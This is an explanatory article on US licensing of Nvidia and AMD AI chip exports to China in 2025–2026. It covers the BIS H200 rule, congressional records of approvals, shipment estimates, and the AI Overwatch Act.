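The US government reopened the Chinese market twice, for the H20 in July 2025 and for the much more powerful H200 in January 2026. By May 2026 it had approved sales of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, almost a third of them to companies on the Pentagon list. Nvidia stopped shipping after late October. Its revenue suggests that no more than about 130,000 of its chips had arrived by then, mainly because Beijing held purchases down.

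### Three months without the H20

When the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, it told Nvidia that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The worry was reasonable because Nvidia had kept the H20's links fast enough to join thousands of chips into one machine.

In July the government said it would grant licences for the same chip after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal under which China would supply rare-earth magnets, and said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. In August President Trump called the H20 obsolete and announced that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue from sales to China. If the chip was dangerous in a supercomputer in April, taking a share of the revenue did not make it safer. But officials may have thought the danger small and the magnets more important, since American weapons need them.

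Chinese companies then bought very few H20s. At the end of July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from ordering it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion worth in the part of the spring quarter before Washington stopped the sales.

### The H200 rule

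On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The decision followed a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, AsiaOne reports. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance of the H20 and about twice the computing power of Huawei's newest chip.

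The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in its January 2026 rule. To get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, an exporter has to meet these conditions:

- The sale must not delay any American customer's order, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans.
- The TPP of all the units of a product sent to China can't exceed half the TPP of those shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch.
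- An American laboratory with no stake in the sale must test a sample of every shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and the exporter must describe the security of the building. The exporter must also list any companies from China and several other countries that will rent the chips remotely.
- The chips must not be for military or military-intelligence use, and military users must not get remote access to them.

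The cap is generous for an older chip because it counts all US deliveries since launch. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China even after the Americans had stopped ordering them. The supply condition looks harder to meet, because Nvidia was already short of chips in August 2026 and TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with closely related processes. A strict official could probably use this condition to refuse almost any large Chinese order.

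Trump also said that the United States would receive 25 per cent of the sales. The BIS rule doesn't mention this share. The government collects it through a tariff on imported chips, introduced at the same time as the rule and with the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The H200 incurs the tariff because it has to pass through the United States on its way to China, instead of going straight there from Taiwan, where TSMC makes it. The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States, and the laboratory test has to take place there.

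The route is probably roundabout because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The arrangement also gives the government a financial interest in approving licences, though not a large one. A 25% share of the $2.4 billion Nvidia earned from licensed sales in its best quarter would be $600 million.

### Could anyone check the ban on military use?

The rule relies mostly on the companies' own statements. The exporter "confirms" that the chips aren't for military use, and the buyer explains how it will keep military customers out. The laboratory checks that a chip is no more powerful than the application says, but not who will use it. BIS says it will routinely check the companies' statements by any methods it thinks appropriate, but the rule doesn't require anyone to visit the data centre after delivery.

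A company on the Pentagon list isn't automatically a "military end user" under BIS's rules. That term covers armed forces, police and intelligence services, and organisations whose work is intended to support military uses. It doesn't necessarily include a company like Tencent, which mostly sells games, advertising and cloud services.

If Alibaba receives 75,000 H200s for its cloud business, the PLA could benefit in several ways, some much easier to detect than others.

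A PLA unit could rent the chips under its own name. An honest cloud company would easily notice this, and an American official could look for the unit in the company's customer list. The official could also search PLA procurement notices for contracts with Alibaba, as outside researchers have done. These checks depend on Alibaba keeping truthful records and the PLA continuing to publish its notices.

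A contractor could also rent the chips to train a targeting model for the PLA. Alibaba might see only an ordinary software company paying for computing time. To find the military customer, someone would have to investigate the contractor's ownership, its other contracts and perhaps the data it was using. American investigators can do some of this from public records and intelligence, but they can't demand a Chinese company's files without Beijing's help.

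As with DeepSeek, the hardest case is a model that the company publishes for anyone to download. The rule tries to address this when a buyer rents out computing power. The exporter must verify that the buyer won't transfer the parameters of models trained on the chips to any user not disclosed on the licence, unless BIS agrees. The buyer also can't give military users remote access to those models.

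Read literally, this restriction would stop Alibaba from publishing an open-weight model trained on H200s, since nobody can list everyone who might download it. If BIS enforced it, the restriction could cut off the PLA's easiest way to get Chinese models. But Alibaba could train its public models on other chips, and an outsider can't tell from a model's parameters which chips it was trained on. Alibaba could also move work between its own data centres without telling anyone.

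BIS could strengthen the ban by requiring buyers to keep records of large training runs and show them to independent inspectors. It could start with small deliveries and approve more only after an inspection, so that buyers who cheated would risk losing later deliveries. This would give BIS a better chance of catching direct military rentals, but China would have to allow the inspections.

### What the licence records show

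On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records that the government normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

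EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives the numbers for the best-known buyers, including their subsidiaries. The last column shows which buyers the committee said were on the Pentagon's 2026 list.

| Buyer | Approved from Nvidia | Approved from AMD | Pentagon list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance, owner of TikTok | 75,000 | 75,000 | Not named |
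| Alibaba | 75,000 | 0 | Yes |
| DiDi, a ride-hailing company | 0 | 75,000 | Not named |
| Kuaishou, a video app | 0 | 75,000 | Not named |
| Baidu, a search engine | 43,000 | 0 | Yes |
| BYD, a carmaker | 4,000 | 0 | Yes |

These approvals total 572,000 chips, leaving about 308,000 for other buyers. The four companies on the Pentagon list account for 272,000, or 31 per cent of all approved chips.

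Each approved chip has roughly the computing power of an H100 or more, so together they would have given China the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s or more. That exceeds Huawei's expected output for 2026. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips, which would have added far more computing power than the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates China had at the end of 2025. In one application, Nvidia asked to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent.

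The companies may not have been able to legally ship all the chips they had approval for. AMD had permission for at least 300,000, but under the cap it would have needed to deliver at least 600,000 MI325Xs in the United States before it could send them all. That is a large number for a chip that has sold much less widely than Nvidia's.

Over 30 per cent of the chips approved for sale to China were for Chinese military companies. The records marked those chips "Approved, not shipped" as of 11 May, so they don't show who received any. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the share "astonishing" in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), but he described the chips as already sent.

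The Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That timing doesn't explain the approvals for Tencent, which had been on the list since January 2025 and got permission for 150,000 chips.

### How many chips arrived?

In May 2026 Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips but that none had received any. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in July that shipments had begun.

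In the quarter to July, H200 sales to China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million, according to *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia's licensed sales of the H200 and related chips to China came to $2.4 billion. Sales over the two quarters therefore totalled less than $3.3 billion, enough for at most about 130,000 chips at $25,000 each, the low end of Gregory Allen's price range for a leading chip. This estimate excludes any chips that AMD shipped.

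Press reports suggest a similar number. 凤凰网 reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by late August, and Reuters later reported that several large internet companies had obtained about that many. If each of the roughly ten approved companies received 10,000, the total would be about 100,000.

According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, more than four times the licensed sales Nvidia had reported. BIS had also approved at most about 580,000 Nvidia chips by May, not counting AMD's. Later licences might explain the extra chips, and Nvidia may not have counted the stored ones as sold. The 600,000 figure could also be wrong. It doesn't belong in a count of chips that Chinese companies have received.

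Even small deliveries can be useful. With 10,000 H200s working as efficiently as DeepSeek's H800s, a company could repeat the full training of DeepSeek-V3 in about 12 days, instead of the 57 DeepSeek needed. The low total is therefore more reassuring about the growth of China's computing power than about whether any one buyer could train a good model.

### Why Beijing held back

Chinese internet companies wanted more chips than they got. Beijing restricted imports to rely less on American technology, even as those companies faced growing demand for AI, according to AsiaOne. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told CNBC that H200 sales were limited because Beijing hadn't authorised the imports.

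Beijing appears to have rationed the chips, at about 10,000 per company. That is enough for a laboratory to train an important model, but it leaves much of the company's demand to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Beijing may also have wanted to avoid depending on the H200. If Alibaba and Tencent had built all their new data centres around it, Washington could have done great damage by stopping sales again.

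American officials had reason to expect this. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that David Sacks had already described China as "rejecting" the H200 by the time BIS posted the rule. Beijing's limits prevented the large sales that the dependence argument relied on. They also kept the critics' prediction that sales would rapidly strengthen China from coming true on a large scale.

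Beijing's restraint may not last. The government could allow large imports if Huawei falls behind its production plans or if Chinese models slip further behind American ones. US licences for several hundred thousand chips would then matter much more than they have so far.

Nvidia's forecasts aren't much help in predicting future sales. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August the company expected no data-centre revenue from China in the next quarter. It then earned $2.4 billion. In November Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping the chips at all, which is stronger evidence than a forecast. It hasn't said whether it will start again.

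### Did BIS review the licences properly?

When the rule came out, Kessler defended the policy in a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, saying that controls should change with technology and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to the rule, its conditions keep China's computing power from overtaking that of the United States. After the committee published the records, a BIS spokesperson told CNBC that several government agencies take part in licensing decisions.

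BIS had approved about one chip in four, which Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, saw as evidence in the administration's favour. He said it didn't look like approving everything "willy nilly". Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year and the licences came with strict conditions. The H200 is also at least a generation behind what American companies can buy, so the United States could still keep its lead despite the sales.

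This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks BIS approved every request, but a weaker one to critics who object to particular buyers. A company that expects cuts can ask for far more than it needs, and the 75,000 that recurs in the table looks more like a standard allowance than the result of seven separate investigations. Some of the applications that BIS hadn't approved by May might also have been still pending rather than refused.

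The critics found other signs of weak screening. According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said that some of Nvidia's applications named two "fake companies", Maginfra and New Matrix, which he suspected were fronts for smugglers. The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and links to companies under national-security sanctions. Neither company replied to CNBC. Mast said it would be a great concern if BIS had approved sales to them, which doesn't establish that it had.

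Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny". The companies rated the risk "low" on every application, which suggests that they treated the assessment as a formality. But the records can't show whether BIS accepted those ratings, or whether officials used intelligence that doesn't appear in them. The Defense Department normally helps review licences. It either didn't object to selling chips to Tencent, a company on its own list, or failed to persuade the other departments.

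### Congress's answer

Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, the same month Trump announced the H200 sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which Mast chairs, approved it 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, six days after the BIS rule took effect. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) explains that the bill is modelled on the power Congress has had since 1976 to review arms sales. The committee argues that Congress should also review exports of AI chips, because the chips power military command, cyber operations and autonomous weapons. The bill would also write some of the H200 rule's security conditions into law.

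Mast said at the time that Nvidia and others were asking to sell millions of chips to companies like Alibaba and Tencent. Records his committee published ten months later support that number, though not all of the chips were for companies on the Pentagon list.

By December 2026 lawmakers had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence bill. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, according to Faisal. The H200 would presumably be one of those other chips, so the bill wouldn't end H200 sales by itself.

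The 30-day review may give Congress little power to block sales. Congress has never stopped an arms sale by passing a resolution against it, because the president can veto the resolution and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. If the chip reviews work the same way, a determined president could still approve H200 sales. But lawmakers would hear about a licence before the chips left, and companies might be more careful about naming doubtful buyers.

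Opposition from the industry has softened. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, and BIS later put a version of the idea into its H200 rule. At Huang's Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Jim Banks, the main backer of the Overwatch Act in the Senate, complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill and now said it supported the bill.

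A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. That would put into law a requirement much like the one BIS had introduced three weeks earlier. The bill also contains a softened version of the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict more chipmaking machines. Allies would have 150 days to align their controls, according to Faisal.

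As of 9 December, the House had not yet voted on the defence bill, which also needs to pass the Senate and get Trump's signature. Until the bill becomes law, BIS can keep approving H200 licences under the January rule, and Nvidia can resume shipments under the licences it holds if they remain valid and Beijing lets the chips in.
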